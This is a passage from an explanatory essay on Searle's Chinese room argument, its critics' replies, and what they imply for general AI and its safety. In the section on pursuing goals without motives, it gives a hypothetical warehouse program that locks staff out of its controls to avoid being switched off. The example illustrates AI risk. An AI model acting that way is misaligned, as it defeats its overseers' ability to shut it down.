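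AGI safety researchers have mostly set the argument aside too. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, mention Searle in one sentence of their discussion of whether AGI is possible and when it might arrive. They write that Chalmers's analysis "defeats and/or avoids" counterarguments by Dreyfus, Penrose, Searle and the philosopher J. R. Lucas. "Avoids" better describes how Chalmers treated Searle's argument in 2010, since the claim that he defeated it rests on his other work.

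They had little reason to say more, because they define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They argue that this definition measures what matters for control, because when two agents have conflicting goals, one that is much more intelligent in this sense will typically prevail.

### Searle's reply: no motives, no danger

In his 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines far more capable than humans, Searle denied that computers have goals of the kind that could bring them into conflict with people. He also agreed that appropriate behaviour is enough for many purposes. If a computer can fly aircraft, drive cars and win at chess, he wrote, "who cares if it is totally nonconscious?"

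Searle thought it unrealistic to fear that computers would set out to kill people because of their own beliefs and desires. He argued that a superintelligence could destroy humanity out of malice only if the malice were real, and that real malice requires consciousness. Computers of the kind Bostrom feared, he wrote, "have, literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He did find it easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill every human they recognised.

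Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, restates the case sympathetically. Nervous systems process information, and they also produce consciousness, including desire and suffering. People have built machines that process information, in some respects better than brains do, but have no idea how to build one that produces consciousness. So even the best computers don't want anything, and are no more likely than tables and chairs to rise up against people. The comparison is flawed because tables and chairs do nothing. An autopilot doesn't want anything either, but it moves an aircraft's controls in response to instrument readings, and people can die if it moves them wrongly.

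The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made this objection within weeks, in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014). He argued that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, so it does not matter whether the machine is conscious. He noted that Google had worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe, although nobody thought the cars were malicious. Computers that ran the world economy and kept everyone constant company would, he argued, be far more dangerous.

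Hibbard listed several dangers that involve no malice. A machine might corrupt its own observations, or modify the people whose approval it is supposed to earn so that they approve of whatever it does. People competing with one another might also use powerful machines carelessly.

Hibbard said that Searle had things backwards, and quoted a passage in which Searle calls behaviour irrelevant unless the inner processes are right. Using that passage is a little unfair, because Searle was writing there about building an artificial brain, and anyone who wants to reproduce what a brain does, including consciousness, has good reason to care about the processes. But Hibbard's main objection doesn't depend on the passage. To support his claim that superintelligent computers were "not a real danger", Searle needed to show that they would not do harmful things, but he had shown at most that they would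 not do harm out of malice.

Ned O'Gorman, a professor of communication, raised a different worry in The Hedgehog Review (2014). He accepted that computers have no psychological reality but was not reassured, because people already treat them as though they believe and desire things. This danger comes from how people behave, so it exists whatever the machines are like inside.

### Pursuing a goal without wanting anything

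The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, explained how a machine could pursue a goal without having motives in Searle's sense. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) points out that Bostrom had explicitly avoided assuming that a superintelligence would be conscious. In a footnote that Searle's review did not mention, Bostrom said that such a machine could have true intentionality, contrary to Searle's view, but that this seemed irrelevant to the book.

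On MIRI's account, what matters is that a system selects actions for their effects. It needs a way to predict the outcomes of its possible actions, a way to score those outcomes, and a rule for choosing the action with the best expected score:

expected score of an action = sum over possible outcomes of P(outcome if it takes the action) × score of the outcome

Deep Blue worked in broadly this way when it compared the positions its moves could lead to. Searle objected that it had not literally played chess, but his own chess room shows why that objection would not help an opponent. The man inside has no wish to win, yet the room's moves defend its king and attack the opponent's. An opponent would therefore do better to study those moves than to ask whether the room wants to win.

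The same kind of process can produce something that looks like a wish to survive. Suppose a program runs a warehouse and scores outcomes by how many orders it ships in a month. It predicts 10,000 orders if it keeps running and 4,000 if the staff switch it off, which it considers 50% likely, so its expected score is 7,000. If it can lock the staff out of the controls without reducing shipments, doing so raises its expected score to 10,000. The program will therefore lock them out, though the calculation involves no fear of being switched off or hostility towards the staff.

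The designers could prevent this outcome by removing the action or penalising it heavily, but they would have to think of it first. Stuart Russell made the point more generally in a reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks and others, which MIRI quotes. The main concern, he wrote, is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". If a system optimises something that depends on only some of the variables it can affect, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, if the warehouse program's score counts only orders shipped, it doesn't penalise running the forklifts at unsafe speeds.

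MIRI also gives an example in which nobody intended harm. In 2012, faulty code in the trading algorithms of Knight Capital, a financial firm, made millions of trades in forty-five minutes and cost the firm $440 million. The code efficiently carried out instructions its programmers had not meant to give.

Searle could have described all of these cases as accidents with badly designed tools. Levine also accepts that people can misuse computers, as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactions. If that is all Searle meant, he and his critics agree about what might happen and disagree about whether to call it an attack. In that case, his argument does not show that superintelligent computers are safe, because a machine can do harm without malice, as a reactor does when it melts down.

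These replies show that a machine doesn't need motives to be dangerous, but they don't show that anyone can build a machine that plans well across the whole range of human affairs. MIRI says that Bostrom's argument assumes a more general version of Deep Blue is possible. It also concedes that matching human planning might require human-like consciousness, because nobody knows what consciousness does for people.

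Searle's reassurance would fail even with that concession. A machine that planned as well as people could be dangerous without any motives if such planning does not require consciousness. If it does, the machine would be conscious and might have real motives, including bad ones. To be reassured, one would have to believe that nobody can build such a machine, which Searle's remarks about motivation don't show.

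### Does autonomy require motives?

OpenAI's charter requires an AGI to be highly autonomous, and Searle said that computers have no autonomy. If autonomy meant the same thing in both cases, no computer could satisfy the charter.

The charter is about how well a system does its work, so "autonomous" there probably means that the system can carry on without someone directing each step. Newell and Simon had this in mind when they spoke of computers as agents "capable of handling on their own the full contingencies of the natural world". In Searle's sense, by contrast, an autonomous being acts on its own beliefs and desires, and must be conscious to have any.

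AI researchers also use "agent" without implying motives. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, following Russell and Norvig's textbook, defines an agent as "an entity that perceives and acts". The term covers people, robots, software and corporations. A robot that moved boxes all night without help would meet the definition even if, as Searle might answer, a corporation has motives only because the people in it do.

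Work is harder when nobody has said exactly what to aim for, as in running a company or choosing a research topic. The worker has to turn a vague instruction into particular aims, and give some of them up when circumstances change. Choosing actions by their predicted effects can generate some of these aims. Everitt and colleagues describe how very different final goals can lead to the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources, because these help with almost anything. An employee likewise spends most of the day on tasks that serve ends set by someone else.

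One could still argue that people persist through months of setbacks because they care about the result, and that a machine that cared about nothing would give up or drift. This is a version of the necessity premise, with motives in place of understanding. It is a claim about behaviour, so people can test it by giving machines long projects. If the machines failed, the cause might instead be poor memory or bad predictions. The chess room suggests that wanting to win is not always necessary for pursuing a win to the end, though chess is much simpler than running a company.

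Some conceptions of AGI, like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, avoid the question. According to Everitt and colleagues, Eric Drexler, a researcher on future technologies, holds that AGI does not have to be an agent with long-term plans. In his view, a collection of AI tools that automated more and more of AI research could become superhumanly capable without any part of it pursuing its own goal. Others, including Bostrom, doubt that people would stop at such tools, because a tool becomes more useful the more tasks people can hand over to it.

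### What this attitude leaves undecided

A researcher who measures intelligence by behaviour can avoid Searle's objection as long as they don't treat a machine's success as proof that it has a mind. Anyone who does is asserting what Searle calls strong AI and has to answer his objection. Turing comes close to this with his oral examination.

Whether a machine has a mind may also matter morally. MIRI compares such machines to bears, whose behavior people can predict and guard against without knowing whether they are conscious. But whether bears are conscious affects how people ought to treat them. If an AGI were conscious, its happiness and suffering would matter too. People could not tell from an AGI's performance alone whether switching it off or making it work without rest could harm it.

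The question would be hard to avoid for some uses of the technology, such as uploading, in which people would transfer their minds to computers. Chalmers devotes part of his 2010 paper to this possibility. An upload might talk and behave just as the original person did, and that could be enough to predict its effect on the world. But someone deciding whether to be uploaded would also want to know whether the upload would be conscious, and whether it would be them. If Searle is right that running a program is not sufficient for a mind, they could not infer either from a perfect imitation of their behaviour.

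## How do critics answer the argument, and what does each answer imply for general AI?

Searle's critics, unlike the researchers who set his argument aside, think his conclusion is false or unproven. Most agree that the man in the room understands no Chinese, but they disagree with Searle about what follows, and with one another about what a machine would need in order to understand. If AGI requires understanding, most of their answers would remove Searle's argument as an obstacle, but one could mean that AGI needs a body.

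### The system as a whole

Critics most often answer that the system as a whole understands Chinese, even if the man does not. On this view, known as the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stock of Chinese symbols and his notes.

Block (1995), in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, described the man in the room as doing the job of a computer's central processing unit, the chip that carries out instructions. A blackboard shows a number, say 17, so when a slip of paper comes under the door, the man takes down book 17 and looks up the squiggles on the slip. Following the book's instructions, he consults his scratch pad, changes some of the marks on it, writes certain other squiggles on a new slip and pushes that out. Then he changes the number on the board to 193 and waits. The processor is only one of a computer's many components,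 and Block saw no reason to expect it to understand whatever the whole machine understands.

Block also objected to the form of Searle's inference. If Bill has never sold uranium to North Korea, it does not follow that Bill's company has never done so. Similarly, if the man does not understand Chinese, it does not follow that the system does not understand it. The argument therefore has a gap, even if nobody can prove that the system does understand.

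Searle found it absurd that a man and some bits of paper could together understand what the man alone does not. He then imagined that the man memorises the rules and the symbols and does every step in his head. The whole system is now inside the man, and he still has no idea what the symbols mean. Searle concluded that the system cannot understand them either, because it is just a part of him.

But this inference also has a gap, because a part of a person can do things that the person cannot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of catching a cricket ball. Parts of the brain solve the necessary equations, though few cricketers could solve them on paper.

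Block argued that if the man memorised the rules, there would be two thinkers in one body. He imagined the man simulating a Chinese speaker as a nine-to-five job. During working hours, the man responds to everything as the program dictates. If somebody speaks to him in English, he may answer with a badly pronounced "No speak English" that he might not recognise as English. After five, he reacts to Chinese as any other monolingual English speaker would. If the Chinese speaker decides to become a magician, he can make plans in Chinese, but they are interrupted every evening and end if the man resigns. The two have different knowledge and plans, and the man is unaware of the other's thoughts. Block pointed out that in people with multiple personalities, one personality is often unaware of another's thoughts, so the man's unawareness does not show that there are no such thoughts.

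Searle had anticipated the idea that the man contains two subsystems. He said that the English one knows the stories are about restaurants and hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He accused his critics of insisting without argument that the system must understand. The charge is fair against anyone who infers understanding from the answers alone, but Searle's description of the Chinese subsystem also assumes what he needs to show. It describes what the man knows about the symbols, and his critics deny that this is the relevant knowledge.

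Block was unsure that the Chinese system would be conscious, because he suspected that consciousness might depend on what carries out the symbol processing as well as on the processing. Searle argued elsewhere that intentionality requires consciousness. If Searle's claim and Block's suspicion are both correct, the Chinese system has no real thoughts. Block considered this the heart of Searle's position, although it relies on a premise that the thought experiment does not provide.

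If the systems reply is right, a computer can understand by running a suitable program, so a requirement for understanding would not rule out building an AGI on ordinary hardware. Developers would still have to find that program, and the systems reply doesn't help them do so, because its defenders accept Searle's assumption that the room already gives fluent answers.

### A mind that the program creates

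Marvin Minsky and some other AI researchers gave a variant of this answer, now called the virtual mind reply, when Searle's paper appeared. They held that the running program may create a new agent, distinct from both the man and the whole system. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares such agents to characters in a video game. One console can run a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, and nobody concludes that the console is both clever and stupid.

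David Cole meant his questions about height and breakfast to support this reply. The room's answers would not give the man's height or describe his breakfast, and his memories and opinions would play no part in producing them. So if anyone means those answers, it is someone other than the man.

Cole then supposed that a single program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers express one set of memories and beliefs, including that the speaker knows no Korean, while the Korean answers express a different set, including that the speaker knows no Chinese. If the whole system were both the Chinese speaker and the Korean speaker, the two speakers would be the same individual. But one knows Korean and the other doesn't. Cole concluded that neither could be identical with the system, or with the man who runs it.

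This does not prove that either speaker exists. A novelist can invent two characters who know different languages, and neither of them understands anything. But Cole argued only that if the program did create someone who understood Chinese, that person would not be the man, so the man would report understanding nothing whether or not such a person existed. His report is therefore not evidence either way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made the same complaint, writing that Searle had "done nothing to discount the possibility of simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities".

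The physicist Roger Penrose thought it very implausible that a person working through a set of rules could produce a disembodied understanding that doesn't affect their own consciousness. Roger Sperry's split-brain experiments may be a partial precedent for such a separate understanding, since they suggest that one brain can support two centres of consciousness. Searle could reply that both centres are made of brain tissue, so they don't show what a program can do.

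Another difficulty is saying what the new understander would be. Olson (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that if there is thought, something must be doing the thinking. He asked whether that would be the computer, some part of it, the program or something else, and found no satisfying answer. Defenders of virtual minds need to explain what the thinker is, though they could reply that philosophers have had much the same trouble with people.

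For AGI, virtual minds would matter mainly to people testing a machine. One computer might support several minds with different knowledge and aims, so testing one would not reveal what the others could do. Even without such minds, a chatbot playing a character who knows no Korean may run on a system that can answer in Korean.

### Does a machine need a body?

Critics who give the robot reply concede more to Searle. They agree that a computer shut in a room could not know what a hamburger is. People know because they have seen, made or eaten hamburgers, or have connected what they heard about them with things they had seen. A computer that controlled a robot with cameras and arms might learn in a similar way.

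Searle answered by putting the man inside the robot, where the camera only gives him more symbols to match. He also said that this reply abandons strong AI, because it adds causal relations with the outside world to the program. He was right, since someone who thinks a robot understands because of its camera no longer thinks that the program is enough. But a person who only wants to know whether a machine can understand might be happy to give up strong AI if a robot could understand.

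The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed that a program alone was not enough for understanding, but he thought Searle's answer about the robot was a fallacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Fodor objected that a man sitting in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between its symbols and the world, which does not show that every link would fail. He admitted that nobody knew which links were right. By 1991 he had gone further and claimed that the man was not running the program at all, because a symbol must cause its effect directly, with no man in between. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" criticism he had received. Fodor's claim is hard to accept, since it seems to imply that Turing's human computers, who worked through a book of rules, were not computing.

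Fodor's earlier objection is stronger, and theories that explain meaning by causal connections to the world support it. On such theories, roughly, a system has the concept of a kiwi if it uses an internal state to represent the presence of kiwis and that state has a suitable causal connection to real ones. This gives an answer to Searle's point that the same symbols could stand for chess moves or stock market predictions. Suppose one of the robot's internal states occurs when a hamburger is in front of the camera, and makes the arm reach for it. Reading that state as a share price would not help an onlooker predict what the arm does next. Similarly, a photograph of Turing is a photograph of Turing even if a viewer mistakes him for someone else.

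Searle did not accept these theories. He still treated meaning as subjective and tied to consciousness, so a causal link that nobody is aware of could not supply meaning in his sense. The example of the man in the robot does not settle this disagreement, because the man's ignorance of what the symbols stand for is a problem only if Searle's view of meaning is correct.

If AGI requires understanding, and understanding requires senses and limbs, then an AGI needs a body. This would not make AGI impossible, since people already build robots, but it could make it slower and more expensive to develop, especially if a machine had to learn by handling real objects one at a time. How much slower and more expensive would depend on which connections to the world understanding requires. A camera might be enough. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that natural selection or learning had to produce the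 connections, so a perfect copy of a person, formed by chance when lightning struck a swamp, would have no beliefs. By that standard, a machine would also need a suitable history, though it could perhaps acquire one by learning.

Other philosophers who explain meaning causally think a body is unnecessary. They hold that a state can get its meaning from its connections to other states of the same system. A computer's state could represent a kiwi because it is linked to states representing birds and flightlessness, which are linked to others in turn, like entries in a dictionary. If they are right, a computer with no camera could understand. Searle's critics therefore disagree about whether understanding requires a body, and anyone who cites the robot reply as a reason to expect general AI to be delayed has to defend one side of that dispute.

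They also need the premise that general intelligent behaviour requires understanding, which the robot reply does not support. (Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who largely sides with Searle, doubts that a machine could pass even a written Turing test without drawing on sensory and motor abilities, but that is a separate argument about performance.)

### Simulating and replacing the brain

The rules in Searle's room could be of any kind, including rules that simulate the firing of every neuron in a native Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story and answers questions about it. Defenders of the brain simulator reply say that a machine following these rules would understand Chinese, and that anyone who denied this would also have to deny that the speaker understands it.

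Searle thought this an odd thing for a supporter of strong AI to say, because the attraction of strong AI was that psychologists could explain the mind without studying the brain. He then changed the thought experiment so that the man operates a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The rule book tells him which valves to turn to produce an answer in Chinese. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the man could in principle carry out the whole procedure in his imagination instead. In his view, the simulation reproduces the pattern of neuron firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

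The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that Searle now has to rely on a feeling that waterworks cannot understand. In the original room, he could report from his own point of view that he understood nothing, but a man who turns valves is only helping to run a large machine. Leibniz's visitor had the same feeling in the mill, and he would also have it inside an enlarged human brain, where he would see chemicals squirting between cells and nothing that looked like understanding.

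Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, made a similar objection to the gymnasium example that Searle used against neural networks. No neuron in a person's brain understands English, although the whole brain does, so the fact that no individual in the gym understands Chinese proves nothing. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with over 10^3 connections. With one person for each neuron and a child to run messages for each connection, a fair simulation would need at least 10^14 people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. The Churchlands thought that if anyone did build such a system, with all its pathways faithful to the human ones, it would be natural to assume that it could think. They did not claim to know this, because their theory of how brains work might be wrong.

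Searle allowed that a big enough gym might have mental features, but said that these would have nothing to do with the computation, which one man could do without understanding Chinese. His answer again relies on the claim that the man's lack of understanding settles the matter, and defenders of the systems reply had already rejected that claim.

A version from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn is harder for Searle to answer. Pylyshyn imagined replacing a person's brain cells one by one with chips, each with the same inputs and outputs as the original cell. The person would go on talking exactly as before. Pylyshyn suggested that, on Searle's view, the only change would be that "you would eventually stop meaning anything by it".

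The Stanford Encyclopedia combines gradual neuron replacement with the Chinese room. A man called Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons, and surgeons install an artificial neuron beside each one that fails. Unknown to Otto, Searle operates these by radio. When a light goes on in the room, Searle consults his instructions and works some switches, and the artificial neuron releases its chemicals just as the natural one would have. As the disease spreads, Searle takes over more of Otto's brain, and nobody who talks to Otto notices. If Otto stops understanding, he does so either abruptly, when some particular neuron fails, or gradually, while insisting that nothing has changed. Chalmers uses cases like this to argue that the finished system would still have the mental properties of the original. Since Searle never thought that behaviour reveals understanding, he could accept that Otto's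 fades, which is strange but not contradictory.

Neuron replacement also gives a separate argument that AGI is possible in principle:

1. What a person says and does depends on the signals that their neurons send to one another and to their muscles.
2. For any neuron, someone could in principle make a device that responds to every input as the neuron would.
3. Replacing the neuron with this device leaves the rest of the nervous system working as before, so the person's behaviour does not change.
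4. By repeating this for every neuron, someone could make an artificial system that behaves as the person did.

This argument, like Chalmers's argument about brain emulation, is about behaviour. It holds even if Otto understands nothing by the end, and Searle could accept it.

The second step is the most doubtful. Neurons respond to hormones and grow new connections, so a device might have to copy much more than electrical firing, and perhaps some of it cannot be done outside living tissue. Churchland and Churchland described early evidence that at least some of it can. The engineer Carver Mead had built an artificial retina and cochlea on chips, following the anatomy of a cat's eye and a barn owl's ear. The chips used no brain chemicals, yet they responded to real light and sound with output very like that of the natural organs. A retina is far simpler than a whole brain. The argument counts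 against the claim that AGI is impossible, but it gives no reason to think that anybody will replace 10^11 neurons soon.

### Other minds and unreliable intuitions

According to the other minds reply, anyone who accepts conversation as evidence that a person understands Chinese should accept it for a computer too. Searle answered that his question was what people attribute to someone when they say that person understands, not how they know that others have minds. He thought the room showed that understanding could not be just computation with the right output. He also argued that people credit dogs with minds because they cannot otherwise make sense of what dogs do, and because dogs have eyes, noses and skin like those of humans. In his view, people have no such reasons to credit a computer with a mind once they know that a program accounts for its behaviour.

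Searle's critics reply that if aliens arrived and learned to speak Chinese, most people would probably believe, without waiting for a brain scan, that the aliens understood it. Searle would need to say what discovery inside an alien's head should change people's minds, and why. The psychologist Steven Pinker cites a science fiction story that reverses the situation, in which aliens cannot believe that humans think because they have found that human heads are full of meat.

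Conversation is sometimes poor evidence of understanding, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, ChatGPT answered yes in 2024 when asked whether it understood English words. It also answered yes when asked whether Searle's argument applied to systems like itself, which would mean that it did not understand them.

If the other minds reply is right, we would have as much reason to attribute understanding to a machine that matched people's performance in every area as we have to attribute it to people. Its builders would not need to add anything beyond that performance, but the reply does not show how to achieve it.

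Pinker's story also illustrates the wider complaint that Searle relies on a feeling about which things can think. Block wrote in 1980 that the argument "depends for its force on intuitions that certain entities do not think", and Dennett called it an "intuition pump". Dennett and others suspect that the room seems mindless partly because it would be so slow. Cole tried to produce the opposite feeling by imagining that each of his own neurons is conscious. The neurons would wrongly find it incredible that they produce someone who understands English by squirting chemicals at one another.

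Churchland and Churchland built a parallel argument to show how such feelings mislead. They set it in the 1860s, soon after James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves, and gave it the same form as Searle's axioms. The premises are that electricity and magnetism are forces, that light is essentially luminous, and that no force is enough on its own to make anything luminous. The conclusion is that light cannot consist of electricity and magnetism.

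To support the third premise, a critic of Maxwell asks readers to imagine a man waving a magnet in a dark room. By Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, so the room should be full of light, but it stays pitch-black. Maxwell could correctly reply that the man's hand is too slow by a factor of about 10^15, so the waves are far too long and weak for eyes to detect. In 1864 that reply would have sounded like an excuse. The Churchlands thought the Chinese room was no better evidence, because people understood meaning in 1990 about as poorly as they had understood light before Maxwell.

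Paul and Patricia Churchland did not think the room understands Chinese. They objected only to Searle's confidence that no arrangement of symbols ever could. They also expected the rule-based AI of the time to fail, because it took far too long to do things that brains do quickly, such as recognising objects. They expected machines built more like brains to do better. This argument about speed bears directly on whether AGI is feasible because it concerns what each kind of machine can do, whereas their luminous room analogy only removes a reason for pessimism.

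Herbert Simon, who had proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis with Newell, thought that researchers could settle whether programs can understand by looking at actual programs. In "A Chinese Room that Understands" (2002), which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, he and Eisenstadt agreed that Searle had refuted "logical strong AI", the thesis that any program that passes the Turing test necessarily understands. They defended "empirical strong AI", the thesis that a computer can be programmed to convincingly meet the ordinary criteria for understanding. They examined three programs and argued that these understood words because they had learned to associate each word with what it stands for, as detected through sensory input. They thought it easier to establish understanding in a machine than in a human, since researchers can see exactly how the machine works.

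Searle would have said that Simon and Eisenstadt's criteria measure something other than understanding. But he had also written that strong AI is the view that computers with the right programs must be thinking, not just that they might be. Simon and Eisenstadt's empirical claim is therefore not quite the one he attacked. It is close to the claim that programs can have functional understanding, the kind most likely to matter for AGI. That three programs have some functional understanding does not show that a program could have it about everything.

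### A running program is not bare syntax

Searle replied that the luminous room is not analogous to the Chinese room. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects, which scientists could investigate. Symbols such as 0 and 1, considered simply as symbols, have no physical powers beyond causing the next step when the machine runs, so further research could not reveal anything about them that would explain meaning.

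Many critics think Searle goes wrong by drawing a conclusion about running computers from axioms about programs. Dennett pointed out that a program on a shelf cannot do anything, not even add. A running computer is a physical system in which voltages cause other voltages, and it may also control a screen or a car's gearbox. Describing some of its states as 0s and 1s is a convenient way to describe a causal process. Chalmers made the point with a parody, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The mistake is to assume that whatever a recipe lacks on paper, the result of following it must lack too.

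Searle replied that the same program can run on silicon chips, water pipes or beer cans strung together with wire. If a particular computer gave off consciousness as it gives off heat, its materials would be responsible, but strong AI holds that the materials do not matter. He could add that a cake crumbles because of its flour, and that following the recipe with sand would not produce a cake.

The critics can answer that different machines running the same program share a causal structure: their states depend on one another in the same way, so that a different input would have led to a different next state. Dennett thought this kind of organisation was what could give a system a mind. Whether he was right depends on whether understanding is more like crumbliness, which needs certain ingredients, or more like addition, which a machine can do with gears or transistors. The recipe parody does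 not settle that, but it shows that Searle cannot reach his conclusion just from the fact that programs are formal.

In the 1990s Searle made a new argument, that a physical system computes something only if an observer interprets it that way. He claimed that the molecules in a wall move in some pattern that matches the structure of WordStar, an early word processor, so someone could describe the wall as running it. He had earlier objected to the systems reply on similar grounds, saying that by its defenders' standards his stomach would understand things, because it can also be described as processing information. Block, Chalmers and John Haugeland replied that a computer running WordStar would have done something different if the user had pressed a different key, and that nothing similar is true of the wall. A stomach may fit some simple description of information processing, but there is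 no reason to think it fits the description of a program that can converse in Chinese.

If the critics are right, whether a running computer understands remains an open question, and settling it will require a theory of how physical states get their meaning. This makes little practical difference for AGI, since Searle never denied that a program can make a machine perform well. His critics also need not be optimistic about building AGI. Dennett thought that the right program could produce a mind, but for reasons of speed he wrote in 1987 that it was "empirically unlikely" that such programs would run on anything but human brains.

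### How opinion divides

Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for their views on 100 questions. One question was about the Chinese room, and its two main options were "doesn't understand" and "understands" (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*). According to a blog post on the results, SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), 67% chose the first and 18% the second.

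The 67% agree with Searle's verdict on the room, but not necessarily with his argument. The Churchlands would be among them, as would anyone who gives the robot reply. The question also does not specify whether "the Chinese room" means the man, the system or a mind that the program creates.

The same post reports that 33% of the philosophers were functionalists about consciousness. If the two questions had similar respondents, nearly half of the functionalists did not say that the room understands, even if everyone who did say so was a functionalist. Some of them may think that the room has the wrong program or lacks the right connections to the world.

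Language technology researchers have been more evenly divided about a related question. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked them whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand natural language "in some non-trivial sense". The survey came out shortly before ChatGPT, and 51% agreed. Functional understanding would presumably count as non-trivial, so a researcher could agree and still think Searle was right.

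## Could blind rule-following be general at a size and speed that can be built?

Searle didn't need to say how long the rule book is or how long the man takes to answer, because he meant his conclusion to cover every possible program. But size and speed matter to anyone who thinks a real machine needs understanding even if an imaginary one doesn't, since a rule book that works without understanding might be too big to print or too slow to use.

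### A machine that looks everything up

The simplest rule book would list every possible question next to a good answer. Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers record every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. After each new sentence from the interrogator, it searches for conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far and replies in the same way, until the hour is up.

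The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant moves are no evidence of his own ability.

Block used his machine to argue that behaviour alone does not settle whether something is intelligent, because the kind of processing that produces the behaviour also matters. He did not mean that intelligent beings must all work as people do, or that computers cannot be intelligent. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, he wrote, the intelligence it showed would be its own rather than its programmers'.

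### How big the table would be

Suppose that the people outside Searle's room use 3,000 different characters and that each question is 100 characters long. The number of possible questions is

3,000^100 ≈ 10^348

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to hold about 10^268 entries. Leaving out nonsense strings doesn't help much. Even if only one string in 10^100 made sense, the table would still need 10^248 entries. With one entry on every atom, it could cover questions of at most 23 characters. These figures are for a single question. In a conversation, a good answer depends on what came before, so a second question of the same length would square the number of entries.

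Block considered this objection. He estimated that an hour's conversation would require about 10^1500 strings, and replied, "My argument requires only that the machine be logically possible". That is a fair reply to someone who defines intelligence as the capacity to give sensible answers, since one conceivable exception refutes a definition. But it gives no reason to expect that anyone could build a machine that answers well by looking everything up.

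In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculated the longest Turing test such a machine could pass. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about 5 bits of information, or 16.7 bits a second. The number of possible conversations therefore doubles about 17 times every second. He also assumed, very generously, that a machine can store one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10^-35 metres across. A machine the size of the universe would last for 37 seconds. If the universe were ten times as wide, the machine would last about half a second longer. With a more realistic storage density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, a machine with a radius of one mile would last less than six seconds.

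Some writers treat Searle's rule book as a table of this kind. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) calls the room "an impossible scenario" partly because the table would grow exponentially with the length of the questions. But Searle modelled his room on Schank's programs, which combined a stored script with rules for using it. The objection rules out only rule books written as tables.

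### Where the table would come from

The computer scientist Drew McDermott doubted that an enormous table would be as stupid as Block supposed. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, pointed out that each reply in the table would need a list of times at which to type its characters, as well as the words. Aunt Bertha would probably need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so answering both equally quickly would reveal that the machine was not human.

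McDermott then asked readers to suppose that cognitive scientists had written a program that models a human mind. Another program could use this model to work out a reply to every possible conversation and store the replies in a table. No person would have thought of the replies, so nobody could say that all the intelligence belonged to the programmers. McDermott regarded the table as an optimised version of the model, and argued that anyone who credits the model with mental states should credit the table with them too.

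One could answer that the thinking took place while the model was filling the table, and that the table only replays it. Searle would not need this answer, because he would not credit the model with mental states. But McDermott's example shows that a table is no shortcut to AGI, because to fill it automatically, engineers would already need a compact program that could do everything the table does.

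### Levesque's summation room

If a rule book can't list the answers, it has to contain some way of working them out. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque used a simpler room to argue that a man who memorised such a book would have learned the skill itself. The man in this room doesn't know how to add. People hand him lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and he has to hand back each list's sum.

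Levesque first imagined a book, Book A, that contains every answer. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The man goes to the chapter given by the first number, then to the section given by the second, and continues until he reaches the sum and copies it out. He is not adding, and would not be even if he had memorised the book.

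The man with Book A produces perfect sums without knowing how to add, which seems to support Searle, but the book can't exist because it would need 10^200 entries. A partial version wouldn't work either. In 2009, Levesque put the most anyone could store at about 10^20 entries. A book of that size would have only a 1 in 10^180 chance of containing the answer to a randomly chosen list.

Book B fits in a pamphlet. It has a grid with ten rows and ten columns, both labelled 0 to 9, and a two-digit number in each cell. It also has instructions for using the grid:

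1. To combine a single digit with a three-digit number, look up the digit with the number's last digit. Keep the second digit of the result and carry the first to the next place. For example, to combine 7 with 058, the man finds 15 in row 7, column 8. He writes 5 and carries 1. Looking up 1 with 5 gives 06, so he writes 6 and carries 0. Looking up 0 with 0 gives 00, so the result is 065.
2. To deal with a column of twenty digits, start with whatever the previous column carried over, and apply the first instruction to each digit in turn.
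3. Start with the rightmost column. Write down the last digit of its result, carry the rest to the next column, and continue to the left.

A man who memorises Book B, Levesque argued, really does learn to add. Many children learn to add in much the same way.

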